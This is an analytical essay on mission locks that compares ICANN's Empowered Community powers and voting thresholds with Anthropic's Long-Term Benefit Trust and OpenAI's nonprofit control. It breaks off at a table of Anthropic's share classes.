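# ICANN's Empowered Community, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit control: what makes outside power over an organisation credible

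## What it means for an outside body to hold power over an organisation

A board of directors runs almost every company and charity, and in most of them only the owners or the directors themselves can remove a director. A few organisations have added a separate body with legal powers over the board, to keep the organisation to a public purpose even when managers or owners would gain by abandoning it. This arrangement is usually called a mission lock. Three prominent examples are the Empowered Community, which holds powers over ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers; the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors of the AI company Anthropic; and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls the business behind ChatGPT. The end of a US government contract led to the creation of the Empowered Community in 2016.

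### ICANN and the contract with the US government

The domain name system is the set of databases that matches the names people use on the internet, such as web addresses ending in .com, to the numbers computers use to find one another. Since 1998 a California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), has managed that system. Its board makes policy with input from network operators, companies that sell domain names, governments, business users, noncommercial groups and others. People in the field call these groups stakeholders and the method "multistakeholder" governance.

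ICANN keeps records that the whole internet relies on. It allocates the global pool of internet addresses, looks after technical numbering with the internet's standards bodies, and manages the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .org. These tasks are called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. Until 2016, ICANN performed them under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

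The contract required NTIA's approval for changes to the root zone file. *The Future of Internet Governance*, a September 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, reports that NTIA never refused one and calls the role, in this narrow sense, clerical. No statute gave the US government authority over the domain name system. A companion agreement, the Affirmation of Commitments, was voluntary, and either side could leave it at any time. Yet internet users and operators regarded the contract as a backstop that would let the US government step in if ICANN became insolvent, failed at its technical duties or fell under the control of a single interest. The contract also ran for fixed terms, so the government could decline to renew it at the end of each one.

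In March 2014 NTIA announced that it meant to give up its stewardship of the IANA functions. NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) describes this as the final step in a privatisation that three administrations had supported, and the stewardship as something that "was intended to be temporary". NTIA asked ICANN to convene stakeholders to plan what should follow, and ruled out any plan that replaced NTIA with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. Some members of Congress feared that hostile governments would gain influence over the internet, and for two budget years Congress barred NTIA from spending money to relinquish the role. A lawsuit also sought to block the transition, but Strickling (2016), then NTIA's administrator, announced that a federal court in Galveston, Texas, had denied the plaintiffs' request for an injunction and that the contract had expired as of 1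 October 2016.

ICANN's stakeholders stood to lose their leverage once NTIA had gone. Under California law and ICANN's bylaws, the board had final responsibility for the organisation's affairs, and ICANN has no shareholders who can vote directors out. A board that disregarded its community would therefore have had little to fear from it. Stakeholders formed a working group, CCWG-Accountability, to deal with the problem. Its *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016) called NTIA "a perceived enforcement body" and asked for a way to enforce community decisions over the board's objection. The word "perceived" was accurate, because NTIA had never turned down a request and its power over ICANN depended on what people thought it might do.

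NTIA treated the handover and ICANN's accountability as linked, so the working group could insist that new powers be in place, or at least firmly promised, before the contract ended. The result was the Empowered Community, an association of five stakeholder bodies with nine powers over the board. ICANN's *Empowered Community* page lists all nine powers.

### Two companies with a mission and investors

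Anthropic makes the Claude AI models. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company offered shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering was the largest in history and that the first day's trading briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the majority of the company's board.

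OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned it into a company called OpenAI Group in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

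Investors have put very large sums into OpenAI since then. In one financing, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). By June OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a further round at a much higher valuation. Unlike ICANN, which has never had investors, both AI companies have investors who expect a return, and a body that protects either company's mission may have to disappoint them.

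### Boards, charters, shares and trusts

Directors hold the formal authority to run a corporation, though they leave daily management to executives. The corporation's charter and bylaws set the terms of that authority. The charter, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, creates the company and fixes its purpose and classes of shares. The bylaws contain working rules for matters such as meetings and elections. A charter's statement of purpose need not restrict anybody, because the Delaware Code allows a company to state its purpose as any lawful activity.

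Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty for somebody else's benefit. In an ordinary company, the beneficiaries are the shareholders. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) explains that directors have traditionally had to maximise the value of the shareholders' stock. Delaware created an alternative, the public benefit corporation, that same year.

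Anthropic and OpenAI Group have both adopted the alternative, the public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, such a corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

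The duty is weak. Directors meet it with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of OpenAI Group is worth about $25 billion. Anthropic's listing has lowered its threshold to $2 million. A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it can keep the report private unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

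OpenAI describes the public benefit corporation as a form that requires a company to advance its stated mission, but the statute only requires directors to balance that mission against other interests, including profit. In a close case, a board would be hard to fault in court for favouring either profit or the mission. The form therefore protects directors who already care about the public benefit but puts little pressure on those who don't, so it matters a good deal who picks the directors.

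A company's owners normally elect its board. An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, but a charter can separate the two. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the directors. Anthropic has separated voting from economic rights further. The Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect most of the board but carries no economic rights, while the business partners who hold most of Anthropic's Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary shareholders and almost no vote.

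A trust can give such votes to people who do not own the company. Trustees hold property for the benefit of others, or for a stated purpose, under a document that defines what they may do with it. The property can be a house, a sum of money, or a share whose only value is its vote.

### Choosing, vetoing and seeing

An outside body can hold power over an organisation by choosing who makes its decisions, vetoing a decision, or seeing information that the organisation would otherwise keep to itself. At ICANN, for example, the Empowered Community can remove a director from the board and reject the annual budget, and its member bodies can inspect ICANN's accounting records.

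The power to choose directors has the widest effect, since directors decide or delegate nearly everything, but it is indirect. Directors owe duties to the organisation and may come to disagree with whoever appointed them, and removing a director after a bad decision does not by itself reverse it. A veto acts on the decision itself, so a budget that the Empowered Community rejects does not take effect. But a veto covers only the kinds of decision listed in advance, and a holder with only a veto cannot make the organisation do anything new.

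Access to information doesn't change a decision by itself, but it helps the holder know when to use its other powers. A body that learns of a decision from the newspapers will usually be too late to affect it. The legal form that CCWG-Accountability chose for the Empowered Community came with a statutory right to appoint and remove directors but no right to inspect ICANN's books, so the group proposed adding an inspection right to ICANN's bylaws.

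### When a power is credible

A power is credible when the people subject to it expect its holder to use it and expect it to work. A holder can use a power and still fail, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and how he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anyone thinking of using a similar power at an AI company now has that precedent to consider.

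Counting how often a holder has used a power is a poor way to judge it. NTIA never refused a request, but that could equally be because its presence kept ICANN careful or because it would have approved anything. A better approach is to ask what must be true for the power to work when somebody needs it, which gives five tests.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Reach | Which of the organisation's decisions can the holder affect? |
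| Entrenchment | How hard is it to change or abolish the power without the holder's consent? |
| Enforcement | Who can go to a court or tribunal if the organisation ignores the power? |
| Willingness | Do the holders use the power, or give good reason to think that they would? |
| Resistance to money | Does the power survive when large sums stand on the other side? |

NTIA's former role meets these criteria unevenly. Its formal power was narrow, since it approved entries in the root zone file but had no say over the ICANN policies that produced them. That power looks better entrenched, at least compared with the Affirmation of Commitments, which ICANN could have left at any time. But the contract ended because NTIA itself gave up the role, and protections against interference by the organisation being overseen can't prevent that.

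Enforcement depends on standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court or tribunal. The 2% rule for public benefit corporations limits standing, so a duty can exist that hardly anyone can enforce. Standing can matter even if lawsuits are rare, because a board has more reason to take discussions seriously if it knows that the other side could sue. CCWG-Accountability expected discussion to settle most disputes, and wanted courts to enforce the Empowered Community's powers only as a last resort.

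Willingness to use a power depends on the people who hold it, and a legal text can only partly secure it. As Stokel-Walker observes, having the legal right to intervene is different from intervening. The holders may be part-time or short of information, and some may be friends of the managers they oversee. Money makes intervening harder still. Amazon's investment in OpenAI includes $35 billion that depends on a public listing or a technological milestone. A guardian who delayed the listing for the sake of the mission could put that sum at risk, and investors, employees who own shares and executives would all know it.

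## The case for listed powers held by a community: ICANN's Empowered Community

The Empowered Community relies more on a written procedure than on the judgement of any single guardian. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016) gives the working group's reasons for the legal form it chose, and *Annex 02* (2016) sets out how the community would use its powers.

### The working group's argument

ICANN's board already consulted stakeholders on budgets and bylaw changes, but only voluntarily. The group proposed requiring a full public consultation, a stage it called engagement, before the board adopted a budget or long-term plan, amended the bylaws, sold substantially all of ICANN's assets or ruled on a review of the IANA functions. If the board and the community still disagreed, the community could move to escalation, a timed series of steps that might end in a formal decision against the board.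 Enforcement would follow if the board refused to comply.

The group wanted the powers written down before anyone needed them. It put them in ICANN's Fundamental Bylaws, which the board cannot change without the Empowered Community's approval, so that the board could not rewrite the rules in its own favour during a dispute.

A list of powers limits the community as well as the board. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), the Empowered Community has only the powers that the Bylaws and the articles of incorporation expressly grant, and anything it does outside them has no effect. It cannot own property or hire staff, and its official address is ICANN's head office. These limits suited the group's aim of changing ICANN's structure as little as possible. But if the board made a harmful decision that the list does not cover, the community could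 only remove the directors responsible.

The group gave the powers to bodies that already existed inside ICANN instead of creating a new electorate. It argued that this would spread power within the organisation and preserve ICANN's practice of deciding by consensus. But some stakeholders in those bodies, such as companies that sell domain names, have commercial interests in ICANN's policies. CCWG-Accountability (2015) acknowledged in its third draft that giving the community more power raised legitimate concerns about the community's own accountability.

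As part of its answer, the group required several bodies to agree before the community could use most of its powers. These thresholds make it hard for one captured body, meaning one controlled by a single interest, to attack the board. But a captured body can also withhold its support from a justified challenge, and a higher threshold makes that refusal more damaging. The thresholds therefore can't "eliminate any risks of capture", although the group expected them to.

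The group also had to convince NTIA that the new arrangement would keep the domain name system stable. The group therefore gave both sides several chances to settle before the community could reject a decision. Deadlines at each stage would stop a dispute from holding up ICANN's work indefinitely.

### The five Decisional Participants

Five bodies make up the Empowered Community. The Bylaws call them Decisional Participants, and each counts once, whatever its size:

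- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO) brings together the regional registries that distribute internet addresses.
- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) represents the managers of country domains such as .uk.
- The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for generic domains such as .com.
- The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) represents individual internet users.
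- The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) represents governments.

ICANN also has advisory committees on root servers and on security. Each sends a non-voting liaison to the board, but neither is a Decisional Participant.

Each Decisional Participant sets its own rules for deciding its position, and those rules can be strict. The ASO acts through the Number Resource Organization (NRO), which coordinates the regional address registries. According to the NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*, the chair may act for the ASO only when all five members of the NRO's executive council agree. A single member can therefore keep the ASO from supporting a challenge to the board.

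Each body also names one person to the Empowered Community Administration, which sends and receives formal notices. These representatives may act only as their body instructs.

### A designator instead of a member

California law allows a nonprofit to have members, who hold legal rights somewhat like those of a company's shareholders, or to have none. According to BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members*, ICANN considered a worldwide membership in 1998, but its current Bylaws state that it has no members in the legal sense.

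CCWG-Accountability first tried to bring membership back. Its first draft, in May 2015, would have made the supporting organisations and advisory committees members of ICANN. Respondents to the public consultation doubted, among other things, whether the whole community could take part fully. The second draft proposed a single member acting for the whole community.

That version raised a different concern. As a member under California law, the body created to keep ICANN accountable would have held certain powers that it could not waive, including the power to dissolve ICANN. Commenters feared that ICANN could not adequately constrain these powers and that they might have unintended consequences.

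CCWG-Accountability attributed these worries to commenters and did not name the board among them. According to ICANNWiki, the board said at ICANN's Dublin meeting in October 2015 that it would help investigate how ICANN could put the alternative, a "sole designator" model, into practice. CCWG-Accountability adopted that model in its third draft the following month.

The Empowered Community is ICANN's only designator, which gives it a legal right to appoint and remove directors without being a member of the corporation. If the board refused to accept an appointment or removal, the community could go straight to court.

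The community has less legal security as a designator than it would have had as a member. Membership would have given it a broad set of rights under state law, which the board could not have taken away by amending the bylaws. The law guarantees a designator only the power to appoint and remove directors. The community's other powers, such as rejecting budgets and approving bylaw changes, come from ICANN's own governing documents. CCWG-Accountability accepted this weaker legal protection because Fundamental Bylaws would protect those powers and because the community could replace a board that ignored them.

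The group's lawyers advised early on that a designator could not achieve everything the community wanted, according to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1*. By the final proposal, they had advised that it could meet the community's requirements with little change to ICANN's structure.

The inspection right that the group added to the Bylaws lets any one of the five Decisional Participants demand, on its own, the accounting books and the minutes of the board and its committees. As CCWG-Accountability described it, the right covers ledgers and financial statements but generally not the invoices and cheques behind them. It also excludes requests that serve a participant's commercial or political interests, and repeated demands for minor details.

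Inspection might not uncover serious wrongdoing, so the group added a right of investigation at the board's suggestion. If three Decisional Participants identify possible fraud or gross mismanagement, ICANN must hire an independent firm to audit the matter and publish its report. The board must consider the findings, but the group did not propose making them binding.

As part of the move from a member to a designator, the group also recommended amending ICANN's articles of incorporation to make clear that a bottom-up process involving all stakeholders determines the "global public interest". Without this amendment, a board could have answered a challenge by claiming that it alone knew what the public interest required.

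### The nine powers

The Bylaws give the Empowered Community the following powers:

1. Appoint and remove individual directors, other than ICANN's president.
2. Recall the entire board, again leaving the president in place.
3. Reject ICANN's budgets, the separate budgets for the IANA functions, operating plans and strategic plans.
4. Reject amendments to Standard Bylaws.
5. Approve amendments to Fundamental Bylaws and the articles of incorporation, as well as any sale of all or substantially all of ICANN's assets.
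6. Reject certain governance decisions about PTI, the ICANN affiliate that performs the IANA functions.
7. Require the board to look again at its rejection of recommendations from reviews of the IANA naming function, including recommendations about separating that function from its present operator.
8. Start a community request for reconsideration, a mediation or an independent review, in which an outside panel hears the dispute.
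9. Take action to enforce its powers and rights, including in court.

ICANN's public summary also lists nine powers, but its ninth is inspection and investigation. The Bylaws cover those rights separately and list enforcement as the ninth power.

The list partly reflects a negotiation. Another working group, CWG-Stewardship, was planning the transfer of the IANA functions, and its plan depended on the community having several of these powers: to reject budgets, approve Fundamental Bylaw changes, remove directors, recall the board and challenge decisions about the IANA functions. The strongest powers were therefore conditions of the transfer as well as general protections against a wayward board.

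The Empowered Community's power to appoint directors is limited because it must appoint everyone whom other bodies nominate. ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. A Nominating Committee chooses eight, the ASO, ccNSO and GNSO choose two each, and the At-Large Community, the wider network of users behind the ALAC, chooses one. The president holds the remaining seat automatically. The power to appoint directors still matters because the statutory right to remove them comes with it.

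Before taking office, each ICANN director other than the president signs a letter accepting that the community may remove them at any time and for any reason. The letter also contains a resignation that takes effect when the director learns of a final decision to remove them. A director who has signed it would have little ground for refusing to leave.

### Rejecting a budget, step by step

Suppose ICANN's board approves a budget and the corporate secretary notifies the Empowered Community on 1 June. If every stage takes the maximum time allowed, the timetable under Annex D of the Bylaws is as follows.

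| Stage | Time allowed | What has to happen | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | 21 days | One Decisional Participant accepts a petition | 22 June |
| Support | 7 days | At least one other Decisional Participant supports it | 29 June |
| Community forum | 21 days | The community and the board discuss the petition | 20 July |
| Decision | 21 days | At least four Decisional Participants support rejection and no more than one objects | 10 August |
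| Notice | 24 hours | The Empowered Community Administration notifies ICANN's secretary | 11 August |

An individual begins the process by petitioning one of the five bodies. The body must decide within the same 21 days, so it has little time to consider a petition that arrives near the end. CCWG-Accountability wrote that any individual could start a petition, but the Bylaws let each body decide whose petitions it will accept. According to *Rejection Actions*, ICANN's slides on the procedure, the ccNSO accepts them from managers of country domains, people directly connected with those managers, regional organisations of such domains, authorised working groups and its own council.

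A petition against a budget must also rest on a significant issue that somebody raised during the public consultation. Stakeholders therefore cannot hold back an objection until after the board votes, and the board has a chance to address it first.

The body that accepts the petition has a week to find a second supporter. This is the hardest deadline to meet in the process, because the other bodies may need to consult their members before they answer. In 2026 the ALAC petitioned against a Standard Bylaw amendment, and the Empowered Community Administration (2026) ended the process because no other Decisional Participant supported the petition in time.

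Once the petition has a second supporter, it goes to a community forum, usually held online and open to anyone interested. Under the Bylaws, board representatives and ICANN staff are expected to attend, including the chief financial officer when the dispute concerns a budget. No decision is made at the forum, but the process ends there if the petitioning body and all its supporters agree that the board has resolved their complaint. For most rejections, they can ask to hold the forum at ICANN's next public meeting, even if that takes longer than 21 days, but they can't do this when the dispute is over a budget.

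The five bodies then have another 21 days to support the rejection, object to it or abstain. A body that does not answer counts as abstaining. Internal rules shorten this period too. The ccNSO's council, for example, has to decide by the fourteenth day, which leaves its members a week to veto the decision.

If enough bodies support rejection, the Empowered Community Administration certifies the result to ICANN's secretary within 24 hours and explains the community's reasons. CCWG-Accountability proposed giving the board 30 days to comply. If it didn't, the community could seek mediation and arbitration, or start recalling the board.

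The full timetable takes 70 days, plus the final day for notice. That is a long time for a board to wait for a budget, but reversing spending that had already begun would be harder. CCWG-Accountability therefore proposed that budgets, plans and Standard Bylaw changes should not take effect during the first 28 days, which cover the petition and support stages. If a petition gained a second supporter in that time, the board would have to suspend its decision until the dispute was over.

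### How many bodies must agree

The thresholds vary with the decision. There are two ways to remove an individual director, depending on who nominated that director.

| Decision | Support needed to hold a forum | Support needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | Two Decisional Participants | Three in favour, no more than one against |
| Remove a director chosen by the ASO, ccNSO, GNSO or At-Large Community | The nominating body | Three-quarters majority within the nominating body |
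| Recall the entire board | Three Decisional Participants | Four in favour, no more than one against |
| Reject a budget | Two Decisional Participants | Four in favour, no more than one against |
| Reject a Standard Bylaw amendment | Two Decisional Participants | Three in favour, no more than one against |
| Approve a Fundamental Bylaw amendment | No petition needed | Three in favour, no more than one against |

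ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), a draft guide to amending the Bylaws, gives the same thresholds for Standard and Fundamental Bylaws. The ccNSO slides describe support from three Decisional Participants as enough for rejections in general, but under the Bylaws it is enough only to reject Standard Bylaw amendments. Any other rejection needs support from four.

Suppose the GNSO, the ccNSO and the ALAC want to reject a Standard Bylaw amendment. If the ASO objects and the GAC abstains, the rejection succeeds by three to one. If the GAC also objects, the rejection fails, even though the community supports it by three to two. Rejecting a budget requires more than three supporters, so it would fail in both cases.

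The limit on objections matters only when three of the five bodies support a proposal, because four supporters leave at most one body to object. Rejecting a budget or recalling the board requires four supporters, so an abstention has the same effect as an objection, and any two bodies can block either action by abstaining. Two abstentions cannot block the rejection of a Standard Bylaw amendment if the other three bodies support it.

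The community needs as many votes to reject a Standard Bylaw amendment as to approve a Fundamental one. If it does nothing, however, the Standard Bylaw amendment takes effect and the Fundamental Bylaw amendment fails. CCWG-Accountability relied on this difference late in its work, when it lowered the threshold for approving changes to Fundamental Bylaws. It reasoned that these bylaws would remain better protected because every change to them still needed the community's active consent.

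A further rule protects the bodies that make ICANN's policies. When a bylaw amendment simply carries out the result of a supporting organisation's formal policy process, the others cannot reject a Standard Bylaw amendment, or approve a Fundamental one, without that organisation's support. This prevents them from using a dispute over the Bylaws to undo another organisation's policy work.

Directors also have some protection. Before a body accepts a petition to remove a director, it must invite that director and the board's chair to discuss the complaint. If the petition reaches a community forum and the director stays on the board, nobody can petition again to remove that director during the same term.

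ICANN's directors must act in ICANN's best interests and not as representatives of the bodies that nominated them. Yet a supporting organisation or the At-Large Community can remove a director it nominated without giving cause, while the other Decisional Participants can only comment. The GNSO, for example, could remove either of its two nominees for putting ICANN's interests ahead of the GNSO's, even though directors are required to do so.

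Recalling the whole board takes the most preparation. Three bodies must support the petition before a forum can take place, and at least one session of the forum must be face to face. If the recall succeeds, the community must name interim directors when it sends the recall notice and appoint their successors within 120 days. This avoids leaving ICANN without a board, but the bodies must agree on replacements as well as on their complaint. Some members of CCWG-Accountability thought support from four bodies was not enough for a recall. They wanted to require all five or to let a single objection block it, and either rule would have let any one body, including the GAC, save the board.

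### The limit on the governments' vote

The GAC already has unusual influence over ICANN. When it gives advice by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects, the board must try to find a solution acceptable to both. CCWG-Accountability's proposal also raised the share of board votes needed to reject such advice from 50% to 60%. If the GAC could vote on every challenge, governments could press the board into a decision and then help block the rest of the community from overturning it.

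The Bylaws prevent this with a rule called the GAC carve-out. When the GAC's consensus advice was a material factor in a board decision, the GAC may discuss a challenge to that decision, but its support or objection does not count. CCWG-Accountability presented the rule as a compromise. It left the board's special duty to governments intact and helped meet NTIA's condition that no government-led body should take over NTIA's role.

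Excluding the GAC leaves four bodies, so the Bylaws reduce any threshold of four to three. Three bodies can then reject a strategic plan that carried out the GAC's advice even if the fourth objects, whereas the usual threshold would require all four to agree. Thresholds of three stay the same, so rejecting a Standard Bylaw amendment takes three of the four eligible bodies instead of three of five, although the GAC would be unlikely to support rejecting an amendment based on its own advice.

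The carve-out applies only to advice on which governments reached consensus. It applies to a recall of the board only if an independent review panel has found that the board broke the Bylaws or the articles while carrying out the GAC's advice. If the community brought a case on an issue to the panel and lost, nobody can petition for a recall on that issue alone.

Whether the carve-out applies also depends heavily on the board. The Bylaws require the board to decide whether the GAC's consensus advice was a material factor and, if so, to say so in its resolution. A petition that invokes the carve-out must cite that statement. If the board played down the GAC's influence, governments would keep their vote in a challenge to a decision they had helped bring about.

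## The case for disinterested trustees who choose the directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The bodies in ICANN's Empowered Community have their own interests in what ICANN decides. Anthropic instead gave power over its board to a few individuals with no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to elect and remove directors, and they follow no petition procedure like ICANN's, so the arrangement depends heavily on their judgement.

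### Why Anthropic wanted trustees

Anthropic published its reasons for creating the Trust in September 2023. It began by describing how company law ties directors to shareholders. Shareholders elect directors and can remove them, only shareholders can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. These ties give directors a reason to put shareholders' returns first, even where the law lets them consider other people.

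Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by negotiating with the company, but the general public can't. An externality is a harm or benefit to somebody outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic argued that the usual rules of corporate governance serve the public worse as externalities grow, and that AI might create larger ones than any earlier technology, from threats to national security to great improvements in health. It added that laws and social norms had not yet caught up with AI as they had with other industries that do great harm to outsiders.

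Becoming a public benefit corporation solved only part of this problem, because it didn't make directors answerable to the public for how they weighed the mission against profit. The shareholders who gained when directors favoured profit would also elect those directors. Anthropic wanted somebody with a shareholder's power over directors but not a shareholder's interest in profit. It called the result "a different kind of stockholder".

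The argument depends on trustees having no financial stake in Anthropic, because trustees who owned shares would lose money if they backed a board that delayed a profitable model. In its 2023 account, Anthropic did not extend this requirement to the directors the trustees elect. Those directors could therefore own shares, even though Anthropic had listed payment in shares among the things that draw directors towards shareholders' interests.

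Morley, Berger and Simmerman gave a similar account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023. Morley, who teaches law at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, helped to design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their article is a good guide to what the designers intended but not an independent assessment. They wrote that Anthropic's founders expected safety and commercial success to go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

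Anthropic shared that view of its ordinary business. Safety research requires the most advanced models, and revenue helps pay for them. The company therefore expected the Trust to deal with rare events that have very large consequences, rather than daily decisions. For example, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks, or secure them against hostile states, before trying to be first to market.

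Those events are hard to recognise. If commercial success usually serves safety, managers can defend almost any release by saying it keeps the company in the lead. The trustees would have to decide for themselves when that reasoning no longer applied, probably under time pressure and against the advice of people who know the technology better.

### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Most trusts exist for particular people, who can complain if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees pursue a stated aim instead. This suits a mission to benefit humanity, since a trust document could hardly name every beneficiary, but it leaves members of the public without a beneficiary's right to complain. The trust agreement leaves enforcement to Anthropic and certain large, long-standing shareholders.

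The Trust has the same purpose as the company. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They therefore have no duty to put safety above everything else. A trustee who disregarded investors altogether would depart from the Trust's purpose, as would one who disregarded the public.

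Five voting trustees exercise the Trust's powers. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow duties ensure that Delaware's courts and law govern the arrangement.

Anthropic had planned for a body like the Trust almost from the start. Its first major investment documents, in 2021, provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company looked for candidates and asked lawyers to find weaknesses in the design. After its Series C funding round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold.

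### From one director to a majority

Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023. The Trust could elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. It would gain this majority within four years regardless of fundraising. At the same time, Anthropic created a seat for investors in the Series C and later rounds, so they gained a director while the Trust's influence was still small.

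Anthropic gave two reasons for moving slowly. First, the structure was an experiment, and a gradual start would let the company correct mistakes. Second, Anthropic believed that a young company works best with few parties involved in its governance and needs stronger checks as its effects on society grow. The drawback was that the trustees had little power over the board while the company was settling its early strategy.

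A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a timetable for the change, under which the Trust would elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November. Anthropic later enlarged the board, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. The share of directors it could elect therefore rose from 20% to 60% and then fell to 57%, still a majority of one.

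A one-seat majority can be lost through a single vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the public offering. Ordinary shareholders elected two directors, holders of a class of investors' shares elected one, and the Trust elected the other four. If one of the Trust's seats was vacant, its three remaining directors could therefore tie with the other three, and the chief executive would normally have the deciding vote.

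### How trustees choose their successors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members themselves, as some hospital boards do. If shareholders chose the trustees, the Trust would be accountable to the people whose influence it was meant to offset, and if the company chose them, the board would be picking its own overseers. Having trustees choose new members avoids both problems, but it leaves them answerable mainly to one another.

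Each trustee serves for one year. Morley and colleagues presented the short term as a form of accountability, because the other trustees must regularly reconsider each member. Under the final prospectus, as Zinner describes it, terms are renewable without limit and the existing trustees make appointments by majority vote. This makes it easy to replace someone who contributes little, but also to drop a dissenter, who could lose the seat within a year of taking an unpopular position.

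Anthropic is consulted on new trustees but cannot veto them. In the original design, the trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. When Anthropic announced a later appointment, it said that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. The final prospectus also provides for advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Executives can therefore argue against a candidate before the trustees decide, but the public has no comparable opportunity.

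Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, which learns in advance whom the trustees want to appoint. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, explains how the stock exchange's rules allow this. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board.

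### Advance notice and access to information

Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Under the charter in force before the offering, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to loops.

If Anthropic planned to transfer such a model to another company, it would have to tell the Trust first. The trustees could advise against the transfer and put their concerns to the four directors they had elected. If those directors still supported the plan, the trustees could remove them and elect others who might stop it. Replacing directors takes time, so the right to notice is only useful if the notice comes early enough. The new directors would also have to use their own judgement, because they owe their duties to the company and the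 Trust can't simply instruct them.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the Trust could block important decisions. In 2023, Anthropic and its lawyers had described a narrower right to be told about certain actions, but not to veto them. The trustees can block a decision only indirectly, through the board.

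The same article called the Trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed the terms that governed it. Four days later, the company filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among them. Investors could then read the terms before buying shares, but the Trust had already existed for three years.

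A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when a request would involve clearly unreasonable expense or effort. The trustees' right is broader than the inspection right at ICANN, which mainly covers accounting records and minutes. A trustee could, for instance, ask for safety test results. But Anthropic's managers would presumably be the first to judge whether a request was unreasonable, and they know far more than the trustees about what information the company holds.

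Anthropic said in 2026 that the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks and effects on society. The company need not follow this advice, but directors have some reason to take it seriously because the trustees can replace most of them.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering closed on 20 November with the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Extra shares for the banks that managed the sale, included in that total, added about $12 billion to the $81.3 billion first raised. In a concurrent private sale, seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought about $26 billion of Class N shares.

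The company's stock now has five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
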